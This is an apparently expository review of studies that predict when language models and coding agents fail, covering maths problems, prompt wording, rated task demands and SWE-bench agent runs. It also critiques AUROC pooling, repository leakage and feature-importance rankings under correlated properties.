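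| Mistral-7B | 516 | 78.5% | 81.4% |
| MetaMath-13B | 737 | 71.6% | 74.4% |

Three of these forests learned more than their accuracy suggests. The *F1 score* for an outcome is high only if the predictor finds most cases of that outcome and raises few false alarms, and *macro F1* averages the scores for success and failure. Their macro F1 was 0.71 to 0.74 for the two Llama2 models and Mistral-7B, whereas always guessing the same outcome would score at most 0.44. The forest for MetaMath-13B scored only 0.55. It had only 289 consistent failures to learn from, compared with 5,162 consistent successes, probably because the model's fine-tuning data resembled the GSM8K training problems.

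The number of noun phrases in the question ranked first, with a mean rank of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.45, consistent with four first places and one second place. The rarity of the numbers in the question and the number of different operations in the solution came next, both at 4.0. The diversity of those operations and the rarity of the numbers in the solution followed, both at 4.4. The need for outside knowledge ranked eighth, at 7.8.

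These mean ranks are hard to interpret because they average over classifiers and target models. A mean rank doesn't show how far ahead the top property was. It also gives a poor classifier as much weight as a good one, and the single decision tree was less accurate than always guessing the same outcome for three of the four target models. Logistic regression has no splits, so its importance scores probably measure something different from the trees' scores.

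Long questions tend to contain many noun phrases and may also need more calculation. To separate the effects of wording from those of mathematics, Srivatsa and Kochmar sorted the training problems into 100 clusters with similar mathematical properties and looked for correlations within clusters. In one cluster of 62 problems, success fell as the number of words rose (a rank correlation of −0.43). In another cluster of 27, success fell as sentence structure became more deeply nested (−0.64). These are selected examples from hundreds of possible combinations of cluster and property, so they show that wording can matter when the mathematics is similar, but not how often it does.

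Classifiers could also predict wrong answers without the highest-ranked properties. The classifiers for Llama2-13B did best with the mathematical properties alone, which exclude the top-ranked noun phrases. For Mistral-7B, the outside-knowledge group was enough by itself, although the need for outside knowledge ranked only eighth overall.

### Finding a student's first mistake

In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) gave six models maths problems, each with a student's incorrect step-by-step solution, and asked them to identify the first wrong step. The models were Llama3-70B, Llama3.1-70B, Llama3.1-405B, GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-72B-Math and LearnLM-1.5-Pro. The data consisted of 1,002 solutions to grade-school problems and 2,077 to more advanced ones.

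The models often failed to locate the error in a student's solution, even when given a reference solution. The best, LearnLM-1.5-Pro, located the error in 64% of the grade-school solutions and 50% of the advanced ones. In another condition, each model rewrote the reference solution to follow the student's method before looking for the error. This raised GPT-4o's score on the advanced problems from 44% to 49%.

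A random forest predicted whether a model would locate the error in a student's solution. The most important property was how closely the student's work up to the error matched the reference solution in meaning, which accounted for 17.9% of the total importance. The error's relative position in the solution accounted for 13.1%, the type of error for 7.2%, and whether the model could solve the problem itself for only 1.1%.

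This ranking is less certain than the percentages make it seem. Srivatsa and colleagues chose a forest over a linear model because its F1 score was 0.996 rather than 0.572, but they used these scores to measure fit to the data. Deep trees can memorise their training cases, so 0.996 does not show that the forest could predict new ones. If the percentages are impurity importances, they would also be biased towards the match score, which can take many values, over the yes-or-no property of having solved the problem.

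The low score for problem-solving ability is supported by a separate test, in which solving a problem was only weakly correlated (below 0.2) with locating the error in it. Qwen2.5-72B-Math is the clearest example. It solved the underlying problems well, but it located only 30% of the errors in the grade-school set when given a reference solution, compared with 45% without one.

Few of the top properties would help a teacher decide when to trust such a model. Someone must find the first error before measuring its position, its type or the match score. When the model rewrites the reference solution, the match score depends on the model's own text, which makes it a run property.

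### The wording of instructions

A question can stay the same while the instructions around it change. Motger, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Predicting LLM Performance from Prompt Linguistic Features*, using a task from requirements engineering, the part of software development that specifies what a system should do. The task was to classify 625 requirements as functional, which describe what the system does, such as checking a user's input, or non-functional, which describe qualities such as speed or security.

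The prompts differed only in how they defined the two classes. Motger and colleagues took 100 pairs of definitions and had a language model, Qwen3-32B, paraphrase each pair 90 times. Each paraphrase was meant to lower, preserve or raise one of 30 linguistic measures. Five target models then classified all the requirements with each of the 9,000 resulting prompts, producing about 28 million answers. The models were Qwen2-7B-Instruct, Falcon3-7B-Instruct, Granite-3.2-8B-Instruct, Ministral-8B-Instruct and Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

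The study predicted each prompt's average F1 score over the requirements, so its results show which instructions work badly, not which requirements a model will misclassify. A random forest with 124 linguistic properties explained 42% of the variation in that score (R² = 0.418). Its typical error was 0.057, compared with about 0.075 for always guessing the mean. Boosted trees explained 35% of the variation and a linear model 16%.

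The property with the highest permutation importance was the share of grammatical links that join nouns into compounds, such as "performance efficiency". Average word length came next, followed by measures of how often the text used conjunctions. Prompts with high values on these properties tended to do worse. Many of these prompts borrowed the vocabulary of technical standards, with words like "maintainability" and lists of up to 23 items joined by "and". Vocabulary variety had almost no importance.

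The four basic text measures, which cover the length of the text, its sentences and its words, had the highest average importance of any group, yet a forest trained on those four alone explained only 0.3% of the variation. Motger and colleagues interpret length as a proxy for compounds, long lists and other dense structures, but a good proxy for a predictive property should predict something by itself. The results fit better with an interaction, in which length affects the score only in combination with other properties, as in the example of the two languages. Overfitting in the four-property forest could also have hidden a weak effect.

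The R² may also be too high. Motger and colleagues used cross-validation, in which each part of the data takes a turn as the test set. They gave each part a similar mix of paraphrasing instructions, but they do not describe keeping all 90 paraphrases of an original in the same part. If they were split across parts, the forest could have recognised paraphrases of originals it had trained on, much as the skill-package forest could recognise tasks from its training data. The paraphrasing only partly worked. Just 31% of the targeted measures both fell when the instruction was to lower them and rose when it was to raise them, so the ranking also reflects whatever else distinguished the 100 original pairs.

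### What agreement between models shows

Motger and colleagues produced a separate ranking for each target model and compared every pair. The rank correlations ranged from 0.86 to 0.95, where 1 means an identical order. Such close agreement is unlikely to come from a quirk of one model or random variation in its answers. It also suggests that the ranking could be a rough guide for a sixth model of similar size on the same task.

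The agreement among the five models does not show that the ranking would hold for other prompts. All five received the same 9,000 prompts and classified the same requirements. If compounds happened to occur in definitions that were poor for some other reason, all five forests would wrongly attribute the effect to compounds. Adding more models would not reveal whether the agreement reflected a real effect or an artefact of the data. The models also had similar kinds of training and 7 to 8 billion parameters each.

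A high rank correlation also doesn't guarantee that models agree about the most important properties. The number of words and punctuation marks in the definitions ranked first for Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct but between 12th and 51st for the other models. Moving one property from first to 51st in a list of 124, while keeping the others in the same order, only lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.99. The correlation mainly reflects whether the models agree on which properties are useful and which are nearly useless. A developer who plans to change the top one or two properties needs to compare the tops of the lists directly.

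### Rating what a question demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (a 2025 preprint, published in *Nature* in 2026) replaces grammatical measurements with ratings of the abilities and knowledge that a question requires. Its 18 scales each run from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and understanding other people's beliefs, and five cover knowledge of different fields. The other two are *atypicality*, which measures how unlikely the question is to have appeared in books, tests or online, and *volume*, which reflects how long a competent person would need to read and complete the task.

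Roughly, a question is at level L if a sample of 10 to the power L people would have more than a 95% chance of including someone who can answer it. At level 3, the sample is 1,000 people, so about 3 in 1,000 could answer. People who can answer become about ten times rarer with each further level. Because the scale does not depend on how AI models perform, a question keeps its rating when better models appear.

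A nineteenth property, *unguessability*, is the chance that a guess would be wrong. It is 75% for a four-option multiple-choice question and close to 100% for a good open question.

Volume is separate from the abilities because a long task can be hard even when every step is easy. Suppose a question contains ten simple additions and the answer counts as correct only if all ten sums are right. A model that gets each sum right 95% of the time will pass only about 60% of the time, although the question requires no more mathematical skill than a single sum.

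GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Its instructions for each scale described every level and gave three example questions per level. To check the ratings, five people rated a sample of questions and then reached a consensus through structured discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with that consensus averaged 0.86 across the scales, where 1 is perfect agreement.

The researchers then tested 15 target models: six from OpenAI (Babbage-002, Davinci-002, GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1), five Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and four small Qwen models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Success rates ranged from 10% for Babbage-002 to 84% for o1. The researchers trained a separate random forest for each model on the 19 ratings.

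The forests predicted GPT-4o's performance best, with an AUROC of 0.881, and Davinci-002's worst, with 0.77. Logistic regression on the same ratings reached 0.852 for GPT-4o, so most of the predictive power comes from the ratings, and the forest's ability to fit thresholds and combinations adds less. The forests' probabilities were also accurate. When a forest gave a group of questions a 70% chance of success, the model solved about 70% of them. Predicted and actual success rates differed by about one percentage point on average, compared with about four for the fine-tuned LLaMA predictor, which had a similar AUROC.

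GPT-4o rated how demanding the questions were, and it was also the model whose failures were predicted best. It may have rated some questions as more demanding partly because they were hard for it, which would help predict its own failures. But the AUROC for Llama-3.1-405B was almost as high, at 0.87, so this bias can explain only a small part of the result unless the same questions are hard for both models.

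The supplement to *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* ranks the properties by permutation importance, averaged over the 15 forests. The top six were:

1. recognising the limits of one's own knowledge
2. unguessability
3. knowledge of formal sciences, such as mathematics and computer science
4. forming new concepts and abstractions
5. logical reasoning
6. identifying relevant information

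Volume was eighth and atypicality tenth. Verbal comprehension was second to last, and understanding other minds was last.

Understanding other minds ranked last partly because of which questions the benchmarks contain. Most questions had a rating of 0 for this ability, and only about 300 could be used to study it. Shuffling a column of mostly zeros changes few predictions, even if the ability matters a lot when a question requires it.

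An average over 15 models can also hide differences between them. The researchers plotted each model's success rate against the level of each demand, using only questions where no other demand had a higher level. The curves for recognising the limits of one's knowledge were steep and similar for all the models, which fits with this property ranking first. The curves for knowledge of social sciences varied widely between models, and large models generally did better on the knowledge scales than small ones. On identifying relevant information, models trained to reason step by step still answered some questions correctly at levels where the others mostly failed.

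### Unseen tasks and unseen benchmarks

A predictor is most useful for questions unlike those it has already seen. The researchers tested this by holding out whole tasks and then whole benchmarks. The table gives the average AUROC over the 15 target models, with more weight on the more accurate models:

| Predictor | Familiar benchmarks | Unseen tasks | Unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest, all 19 ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
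| Forest, top six ratings | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Forest, all ratings except atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Forest, only atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Logistic regression, all 19 ratings | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Forest, average word vectors | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Fine-tuned LLaMA, full text | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

Word vectors are lists of numbers that represent the contexts in which words typically appear, so the average of a question's word vectors mostly reflects its topic. A forest that used these averages did nearly as well as one that used the ratings on familiar benchmarks, but no better than chance on new ones. It had probably learned which topics or benchmarks were hard, which didn't help on new benchmarks. The forest that used the ratings also lost accuracy there, but much less.

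The word-vector forest's AUROC fell well below 0.5 for some models, to 0.40 for GPT-4o. The way the test holds out benchmarks could explain this. When a hard benchmark is held out, the remaining training data have a higher success rate. A predictor with no useful information predicts that rate, so it overestimates success on the hard questions. In the same way, it underestimates success on easy benchmarks. If the AUROC pools predictions from all the held-out benchmarks, it then drops below chance. The same effect would lower the other predictors' scores, though less for those with better information.

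On new benchmarks, the AUROC for predicting GPT-4o's failures fell from 0.88 to 0.83, while the AUROC for o1 fell from 0.85 to 0.71. The researchers attribute the weaker results partly to gaps in the training data, where many combinations of demands never occur, and partly to a shortage of very hard questions. o1 already solved 84% of the questions, and a stronger model would leave even fewer failures to learn from. The ranking therefore applies to models available by early 2025, and repeating it with current models would require new questions.

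For GPT-4o, the forest's advantage over logistic regression also narrowed on new benchmarks, from 0.030 to 0.012. Some of the thresholds and combinations it had learned were evidently specific to the benchmarks it was trained on. For o1, the forest remained far ahead, at 0.71 against 0.61 for logistic regression.

The top six ratings predicted failures almost as well as all 19 on unseen benchmarks. This suggests a short list may be enough, but the researchers chose the six using forests trained on every benchmark, including those they later held out. Unguessability ranked second, yet removing it together with atypicality and volume lowered the AUROC on familiar benchmarks by only 0.01, because the other ratings carry much of the same information.

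Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the work for a wider audience, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B perform on new tasks. The closest figures in the preprint's tables are AUROCs rather than accuracies, at 0.88 and 0.87 on familiar benchmarks and 0.85 and 0.84 on unseen tasks.

Even on unseen benchmarks, these AUROCs cover both easy and hard tasks, so they don't measure how well the ratings predict which of two olympiad problems a model will fail.

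### Length compared with rated demands

Length is easy to measure, whereas producing 18 ratings per question requires a capable language model. The evidence suggests that length is not an adequate substitute for those ratings. In the 2024 maths study, the number of noun phrases, which grows with length, ranked first, but mathematical properties alone worked best for one of the four models. In the 2026 study of instructions, measures of length alone predicted almost nothing. Motger and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Leidinger and colleagues, which found that prompt length did not reliably explain performance across models and data sets.

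Volume is the closest of the 19 ratings to question length. Together, volume, atypicality and unguessability gave an AUROC of 0.74 on familiar benchmarks and 0.64 on new ones, compared with 0.84 and 0.75 for the full set. These three properties still account for a good part of the predictive power, which the researchers treat as a flaw in the benchmarks. A test of reasoning should not depend so heavily on whether the answer is easy to guess or the question has appeared before.

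Unlike a question's length, a high rating for logical reasoning is already a judgement that few people could answer the question, so it is unsurprising that models often fail such questions too. The ratings add information by separating kinds of difficulty, but only imperfectly. The rating for forming new concepts correlated above 0.8 with two others, so its place in the ranking partly depends on how the forests divided importance among the three. A developer may also find it harder to act on "requires recognising the limits of one's knowledge" than on "has a long list joined by *and*".

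### What recurs across the studies

The most consistent result is that forests outperformed linear methods, as they did in the 2024 maths study, the 2026 study of instructions and *General Scales*, although the lead for MetaMath-13B was less than one percentage point. Failure in several kinds of task therefore seems to depend on thresholds in a question's properties or on combinations of those properties. The 2025 study does not add to this evidence because it compared how well the methods fit the data.

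The studies also agree to some extent about reasoning content. Srivatsa and Kochmar found that problems with more varied operations were harder, and logical reasoning and knowledge of formal sciences were both in the top six of *General Scales*. Srivatsa and Kochmar counted the operations in a solution, whereas *General Scales* rated the whole question.

The results for language conflict. Dense wording dominated the ranking for instructions, and reading difficulty was among the top ten properties for maths problems. But verbal comprehension was 18th of 19 in *General Scales*. The range of cases in each study offers an explanation:

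| Study | What varied between cases | Highest-ranked properties |
|---|---|---|
| Srivatsa and Kochmar | Arithmetic problems at a similar school level | Noun phrases, rare numbers, different operations |
| Srivatsa and colleagues | Maths problems, students' solutions and their errors | Match with the reference solution, position of the error, type of error |
| Motger and colleagues | Wording of two definitions | Noun compounds, long words, conjunctions |
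| *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* | Subject, format and difficulty across 20 benchmarks | Limits of knowledge, unguessability, formal sciences |

A property can predict which cases fail only if it varies between them. Motger and colleagues held the task and the requirements constant, so little besides wording could explain a bad result. The questions in *General Scales* ranged from simple date arithmetic to olympiad mathematics, so differences in subject and reasoning could easily matter more than differences in wording. Both rankings could be correct for their own data. To compare the properties directly, researchers would need to measure wording and rated demands on the same questions and train one predictor on both.

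## Which properties of a task predict that a coding agent will fail?

Al-Haque and Johnson found that, for one widely studied coding agent, the size of the required code change and the size of the repository predicted failure far better than the wording of the task description. Their boosted trees had an AUROC of 0.863 on held-out tasks. The ranking of properties is harder to interpret than that score suggests, because the size of the required change can be measured only once a solution exists, and many training and test tasks came from the same repositories.

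### The code change and the repository

Al-Haque and Johnson sorted their 54 properties into three groups. Thirteen describe the patch, which is the code change in the reference solution. Fourteen describe the repository, such as its number of files and the depth of its folders, and 27 describe the language of the task description. They then trained boosted trees on each combination of groups:

| Properties used | Number | AUROC (did any attempt succeed?) | Share of variation in success rate explained (R²) |
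|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 13 | 0.846 | 0.375 |
| Repository | 14 | 0.839 | 0.350 |
| Description | 27 | 0.599 | 0.025 |
| Patch and repository | 27 | 0.861 | 0.401 |
| Patch and description | 40 | 0.850 | 0.380 |
| Repository and description | 41 | 0.839 | 0.361 |
| All three | 54 | 0.863 | 0.406 |

The patch and repository groups each predict failure almost as well alone as together, so they must contain much the same information about which tasks fail. This is a little surprising, since one group describes the fix and the other describes the code around it. Adding the description to either group hardly improves the predictions.

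SHAP values rank the properties by how much each contributes to the predictions. The top three all describe the patch: the number of lines it deletes, the number of separate blocks of code it edits, and the average distance between those blocks. Higher values of each lowered the predicted chance of success. Together they account for 29% of total importance, and they stayed in the top three for all three ways of labelling success.

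The number of deleted lines has a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.406 in log-odds. A downward shift of that size lowers a task's chance of success from the baseline of about 67% to 58%. The fourth-ranked property, the number of folders at the top level of the repository, has a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.153. The highest-ranked property of the description is 16th. The description's length ranks 20th and typically changes the chance of success by about one percentage point.

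Some effects are much larger in individual tasks than on average. In a few tasks with unusually distant edits, the distance alone lowers the log-odds of success by about 2.5, which would reduce the chance of success from 67% to 15%. Properties also interact, and one of the two strongest interactions is between the number of edited blocks and the number of top-level folders. The task with the lowest predicted chance of success (1.3%) needed a patch of only moderate size, but its repository had many top-level folders.

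### Tasks of middling difficulty

Al-Haque and Johnson report that the description matters more for tasks that are neither easy nor hard. For each of the 575 test tasks with predictions close to the average, they looked at the five properties with the largest SHAP values. These included at least one property of the description in 70.3% of the tasks, compared with 26.8% of the easiest tenth and 6.8% of the hardest tenth. The most frequent description property was the number of pronouns per sentence. Pronouns can make it unclear what a sentence refers to.

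Much of this pattern may come from how the tasks were selected. When a prediction is near the baseline, its SHAP values add up to almost zero, so the patch and repository contributions must be small or cancel out. If these contributions are small, a property of the description can enter the top five without having more influence than usual.

The 70.3% is also lower than chance would produce. Of the 54 properties, 27 concern the task description, so five properties drawn at random would include at least one of them in about 97% of tasks. Description properties are therefore under-represented in the top five, even in the middle group. A direct test would compare the AUROC within the middle group with and without these 27 properties.

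### How much depends on knowing the solution

A developer with a new bug cannot measure the patch properties. The predictor does almost as well without them, but the ranking loses its top three entries. The reference patch is also only one possible fix, and Al-Haque and Johnson acknowledge that a task with a simple reference patch may require complex reasoning, or the reverse.

*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) studied 19 agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs from 12 Python repositories. There were 55 tasks that no agent solved, and 12 of them needed changes to ten lines or fewer in a single file. Human annotators had estimated that each of these 12 would take less than an hour.

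Mehtiyev and Assunção compared these 12 tasks with 25 that had similarly small patches and that every agent solved. Five of 90 properties differed at the 5% significance level, roughly the number that chance alone would produce in 90 independent tests. The clearest difference was the number of failing tests that the fix had to make pass, which averaged 2.42 for the unsolved tasks and 1.24 for the solved ones (P < 0.001), though three of the unsolved tasks had only one such test.

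Reading the agents' work gave a clearer answer. The best agent found the right file in all 12 tasks, but in 10 it misjudged where or how broadly to make the fix. One bug in Matplotlib, a plotting library, doubled a figure's resolution each time someone saved and reloaded it on certain screens. The three-line reference patch restores the original resolution before saving. The agent instead edited four files of display code to stop the doubling. The number of lines in the reference patch doesn't measure this difficulty.

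Mehtiyev and Assunção conclude that these 12 tasks invalidate earlier work linking patch complexity to difficulty. That goes too far, because they chose the tasks for their small patches, and agents could still fail more often, on average, on tasks that need larger patches. But a predictor that relied on patch size would rate these tasks as low-risk.

The weak result for task descriptions may also be due more to how the descriptions were measured than to the descriptions themselves. Al-Haque and Johnson counted grammatical features that can make a sentence ambiguous, which doesn't capture what the sentence asks for. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) instead had a language model rate each task, for example on how much specialist knowledge it requires.

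Ge and colleagues took their method from the statistics of exam design. Each agent has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty β, and the chance of success is σ(θ − β), where σ is the function that turns log-odds into a probability. A linear regression predicts β from the ratings, so the method can forecast results on a task that no agent has tried. They combined the ratings with numerical representations of the task's text and got an AUROC of 0.841 on new tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

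This figure isn't comparable with Al-Haque and Johnson's 0.863 because it covers many agents. Knowing only each agent's overall success rate already gives 0.718. The contribution of the task information is therefore the improvement on the baseline, which Ge and colleagues measured for different sources:

| Information used | SWE-bench Verified | GSO | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's success rate only | 0.718 | 0.718 | 0.732 |
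| Ratings of the problem statement | 0.786 | 0.710 | 0.789 |
| Ratings of everything except the solution | 0.833 | 0.728 | 0.797 |
| Ratings of everything | 0.845 | 0.774 | 0.799 |

"Everything" means the problem statement, the repository, the tests and the reference solution. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, the problem statement alone predicts nearly as well as the full set. On GSO, where agents must make programs run faster, the problem statement alone does no better than the baseline, and most of the gain comes from the solution. So the effect of leaving out the solution depends on the kind of task. Ge and colleagues say their experiments can't distinguish properties that make a task difficult from properties that only indicate its difficulty.

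### Familiar repositories

The training and test tasks share repositories, so a repository's measurements could act as an identifier for it. Al-Haque and Johnson did not test their predictor on repositories that were not in the training data.

Suppose a repository has 1,873 files and the agent fails most of its tasks there because the tests are unusually strict. A tree can isolate this repository by splitting just below and just above 1,873 files, then predict failure for everything in between. Al-Haque and Johnson's random forest required at least eight training tasks in each leaf, and eight tasks could all come from one repository. The prediction would be right for other tasks from that repository, but it wouldn't help predict failure in a new repository with 1,875 files.

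They don't report whether this happened, so we can only infer it from how they split the data. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, by EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues, provides some indirect evidence. One of its data sets uses the same model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, in the same scaffold, OpenHands. (A scaffold is the software through which a model reads files and runs commands.) A predictor given the words of the task description and the name of the repository reached an AUROC of only 0.616 on held-out tasks.

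Those data contain 6,306 tasks from 1,823 repositories, or about 3.5 per repository, so the predictor had few examples for learning each repository's failure rate. Al-Haque and Johnson's predictor, which used repository properties, scored 0.839 with about 29 tasks per repository. The difference is consistent with their predictor having memorised each repository's failure rate. It could also be because file counts and folder depth provide general information that a repository's identity lacks, or because the two collections of tasks differ.

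The collections do differ in their sources, which could matter. About four-fifths of Al-Haque and Johnson's tasks came from SWE-Smith and the rest from SWE-Rebench, which is also the source of the 6,306 tasks. The agent failed 52% of its attempts on those 6,306 tasks, compared with an average failure rate of 41% in Al-Haque and Johnson's mixture. If SWE-Rebench tasks are harder, any patch or repository property that distinguishes the two sources will help predict failure in the mixture, which might help explain why the two groups of properties overlap so much. Training and testing on each source separately would check this.

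Holding out whole repositories would test for memorisation. If the repository properties still had an AUROC near 0.84, they would be general signs of difficulty. If their AUROC fell towards 0.5 and that of the patch properties did not, they would have mainly identified familiar repositories. The importance ranking would need the same check, preferably using permutation importance on the held-out repositories, because permutation importance, unlike SHAP values, depends on the outcomes.

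Other researchers already split their data by repository. Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, kept each repository's tasks together when they divided their data to train and test predictors. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) held out one repository at a time because 46% of its cases came from Django, a web framework. With a random split, a predictor could do well by learning about Django alone.

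Ge and colleagues also held out whole benchmarks. With language-model ratings, the AUROC was 0.696 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.743 on GSO, down from 0.743 and 0.778 when the training data included other tasks from the same benchmark. The baseline fell more, to 0.571 and 0.637, so the ratings kept most of their predictive value on unfamiliar benchmarks. The ratings describe what a task demands, which is probably why they transfer better than a measurement that could identify a particular codebase.

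### Hard tasks and failed attempts

EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues illustrate the difference between predicting hard tasks and predicting failed attempts with two Django tasks that the same agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved django-10914 nine times and django-10973 once. A risk score equal to the task's failure rate would be 0.1 for every attempt at the easier task and 0.9 for every attempt at the harder one.

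The ten failures and ten successes form 100 pairs of one failure and one success. In 81 pairs, the failure is on the harder task and the success is on the easier one, so the failure correctly gets the higher score. In one pair, the reverse is true. The other 18 pairs compare two attempts at the same task, which have equal scores, so each pair counts as half. The AUROC is therefore (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90. Within either task, it is 0.5 because every pair is a tie.

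The 0.90 is the *pooled* AUROC. In general, it is a weighted average:

A_pooled = w × A_within + (1 − w) × A_cross.

Here w is the share of pairs that come from the same task, A_within is the AUROC for those pairs, and A_cross is the AUROC for pairs from different tasks. In the example, w is 0.18, but it shrinks as the number of tasks grows. For the 6,306 tasks that Qwen3-Coder-480B attempted, w is 0.000034, so improving a predictor from guessing to perfection within every task would raise the pooled AUROC by less than 0.00002. In that data set and another with 500 tasks, more than 99.93% of pairs compare different tasks.

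Al-Haque and Johnson's predictor uses only properties of the task, so its within-task AUROC would also be 0.5. That is acceptable for their purpose, which was to predict which tasks are hard. In their data, the agent solved 49.8% of tasks on every attempt and 32.5% on none, so the outcome varied between attempts on only 17.7% of tasks.

Information about tasks can help developers decide which ones to attempt. In a simulation by EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues, a model had a budget of two million tokens (the units of text that models process) for 500 tasks. It solved about 167 tasks when they were ordered by another model's success rate relative to their average token use, compared with 53 when it attempted them in rotation. The token counts came from complete records of past attempts, which developers would not have for new tasks, so the advantage in practice would probably be smaller.

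Signs of failure during an attempt are much weaker, at least early on. On the Qwen3-Coder-480B data, predictors that used the first two to twenty turns had a pooled AUROC of 0.660 to 0.672, but a within-task AUROC of only 0.494 to 0.501. For agents built on older Llama-3 models, the within-task figure rose from 0.517 after two turns to 0.653 after twenty. Weaker models also failed more predictably in a comparison of 17 models, where the within-task AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest and below 0.5 for the two strongest.

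Srinivasan and colleagues tested whether a more flexible predictor would help by fine-tuning a small language model to read the first 20,000 tokens of each attempt at the same 6,306 tasks. By then, 87.5% of the attempts still running had included a test run and 32.8% a code edit. The within-task AUROC was still 0.50. Both studies used this collection of attempts, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. However, Srinivasan and colleagues also found near-chance results with simpler predictors in three other combinations of model and scaffold.

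They then simulated restarting the attempts with the lowest scores. With a cap of 75,000 tokens, this solved up to 1.98 percentage points more tasks than restarting the same number of attempts at random. Almost all of the gain came from not restarting attempts at easy tasks, which requires no information about the attempt. Letting every attempt continue solved more tasks at a lower average cost than either kind of restart in 216 of the 224 settings tested.

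When the data come from several models, a predictor can also learn which model is weak. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) examined seven models that each attempted every SWE-bench Verified task once. A score based only on how many other models failed the task had a pooled AUROC of 0.92, while predictors that used the agent's actions reached about 0.62. When two models had different results on the same task, the action-based predictors did better than chance if the weaker model had failed, but worse than chance (AUROC about 0.42) if the stronger one had. They had apparently learned signs of which model was running.

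### Run length and failure

Run length is a especially clear example of a property whose apparent effect depends on which runs are compared. Mehtiyev and Assunção first compared each agent's failed runs with its successful ones. The failed runs were longer for all 19 agents, by 14% to 112%. But agents both take more steps and fail more often on harder tasks.

They then compared different agents on the same task. Across 416 tasks that only some agents solved, successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6. Successful runs were longer on 63% of the tasks. This difference probably arises because the more capable agents often spent more time reading code before editing it and testing it afterwards.

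EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues held both the agent and the task fixed and measured how much text an attempt had produced after one, three, five or ten turns. The amount of text barely predicted whether the attempt would fail (a within-task AUROC of 0.502 to 0.503), although it predicted failure in the pooled data. A forest trained on runs from many tasks could therefore rank length highly because of task difficulty. A forest trained on many agents' runs of the same tasks might instead associate longer runs with success. Neither result would justify stopping an agent because it has taken many steps.

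### Properties of reasoning traces

The same difficulty arises when researchers analyse a model's written reasoning. Fang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Psychic*, tested DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B on three kinds of coding problem. They divided each model's reasoning into segments and used language models to arrange the segments in a tree that shows which ones continue, contradict or rephrase earlier ones. A random forest then predicted from the tree and the text whether the final answer was correct. The most important property, with its share of total importance, varied:

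| Type of problem | DeepSeek-R1 | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a program's output | Number of segments (8.8%) | Variety of vocabulary (13.7%) |
| Filling in missing code | Length of text (10.4%) | Length of text (13.1%) |
| Translating code between languages | Average segment length (11.5%) | Depth of the tree relative to its size (11.0%) |

Some of these rankings come from forests that may be no better than a constant guess. DeepSeek-R1 predicted the program's output correctly in 94% of problems, so always predicting success should be right about 94% of the time, but the forest was right only 88% of the time. On missing-code problems, the forests' accuracy was 79% for both models, compared with about 69% and 51% for a constant guess. The rankings from those two forests also agree. The evidence that the top-ranked property depends on the type of problem is therefore stronger than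 the evidence that it depends on the model.

The direction of an effect can also change with the task. Reasoning that referred often to the code was associated with correct answers when a model had to predict a program's output, but frequent analysis of the code was associated with errors in translation, perhaps because the model kept describing the original program without translating it.

The third most important property for predicting whether DeepSeek-R1's translations were correct was whether the target language was Fortran, which was known before the model began reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 translated 58% of the Java programs correctly into Fortran and 94% into C. Fang and colleagues do not compare correct and incorrect reasoning on the same problem, so longer or more fragmented reasoning may also be a sign that the problem was hard.

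## What happens to the ranking when input properties are correlated?

Correlation between input properties distorts an importance ranking in two ways. A property that adds nothing to the predictions can receive a large share of the importance. Importance can also be spread so thinly across a group of informative properties that each one ranks near the bottom. Tables of AI failures are prone to both distortions because many input properties rise together. Longer prompts tend to have more sentences, noun phrases and reasoning steps, and larger repositories tend to have more folders.

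### Credit for a property that adds nothing

Suppose a target model fails on 60 of 200 prompts, and researchers sort the prompts by length and number of reasoning steps:

| Prompts | Number | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, few steps | 90 | 9 | 10% |
| Short, many steps | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| Long, few steps | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Long, many steps | 90 | 45 | 50% |

Prompts with few steps fail 10% of the time and prompts with many steps fail 50% of the time, whether they are short or long. But 46% of long prompts fail, compared with 14% of short ones, because 90 of the 100 long prompts have many steps. The correlation between length and number of steps is 0.8.

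The Gini impurity of the 200 prompts is 0.42. A tree that splits first on steps lowers it to 0.34, and a further split on length would not lower it any more, so steps gets credit for the whole 0.08 reduction. A tree that splits first on length lowers the impurity to 0.3688, and splitting both halves on steps then lowers it to 0.34. Length now gets 0.0512 of the 0.08 reduction (64%) and steps gets 0.0288, even though the two trees make the same predictions.

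If every property were available at every split, the algorithm would start with steps. But in a random forest, only a random group of properties is available at each split, and that group sometimes includes length without steps. If half the trees start with steps and half with length, length gets 32% of the credit. Adding trees doesn't correct this, because new trees are as likely as the old ones to start with length.

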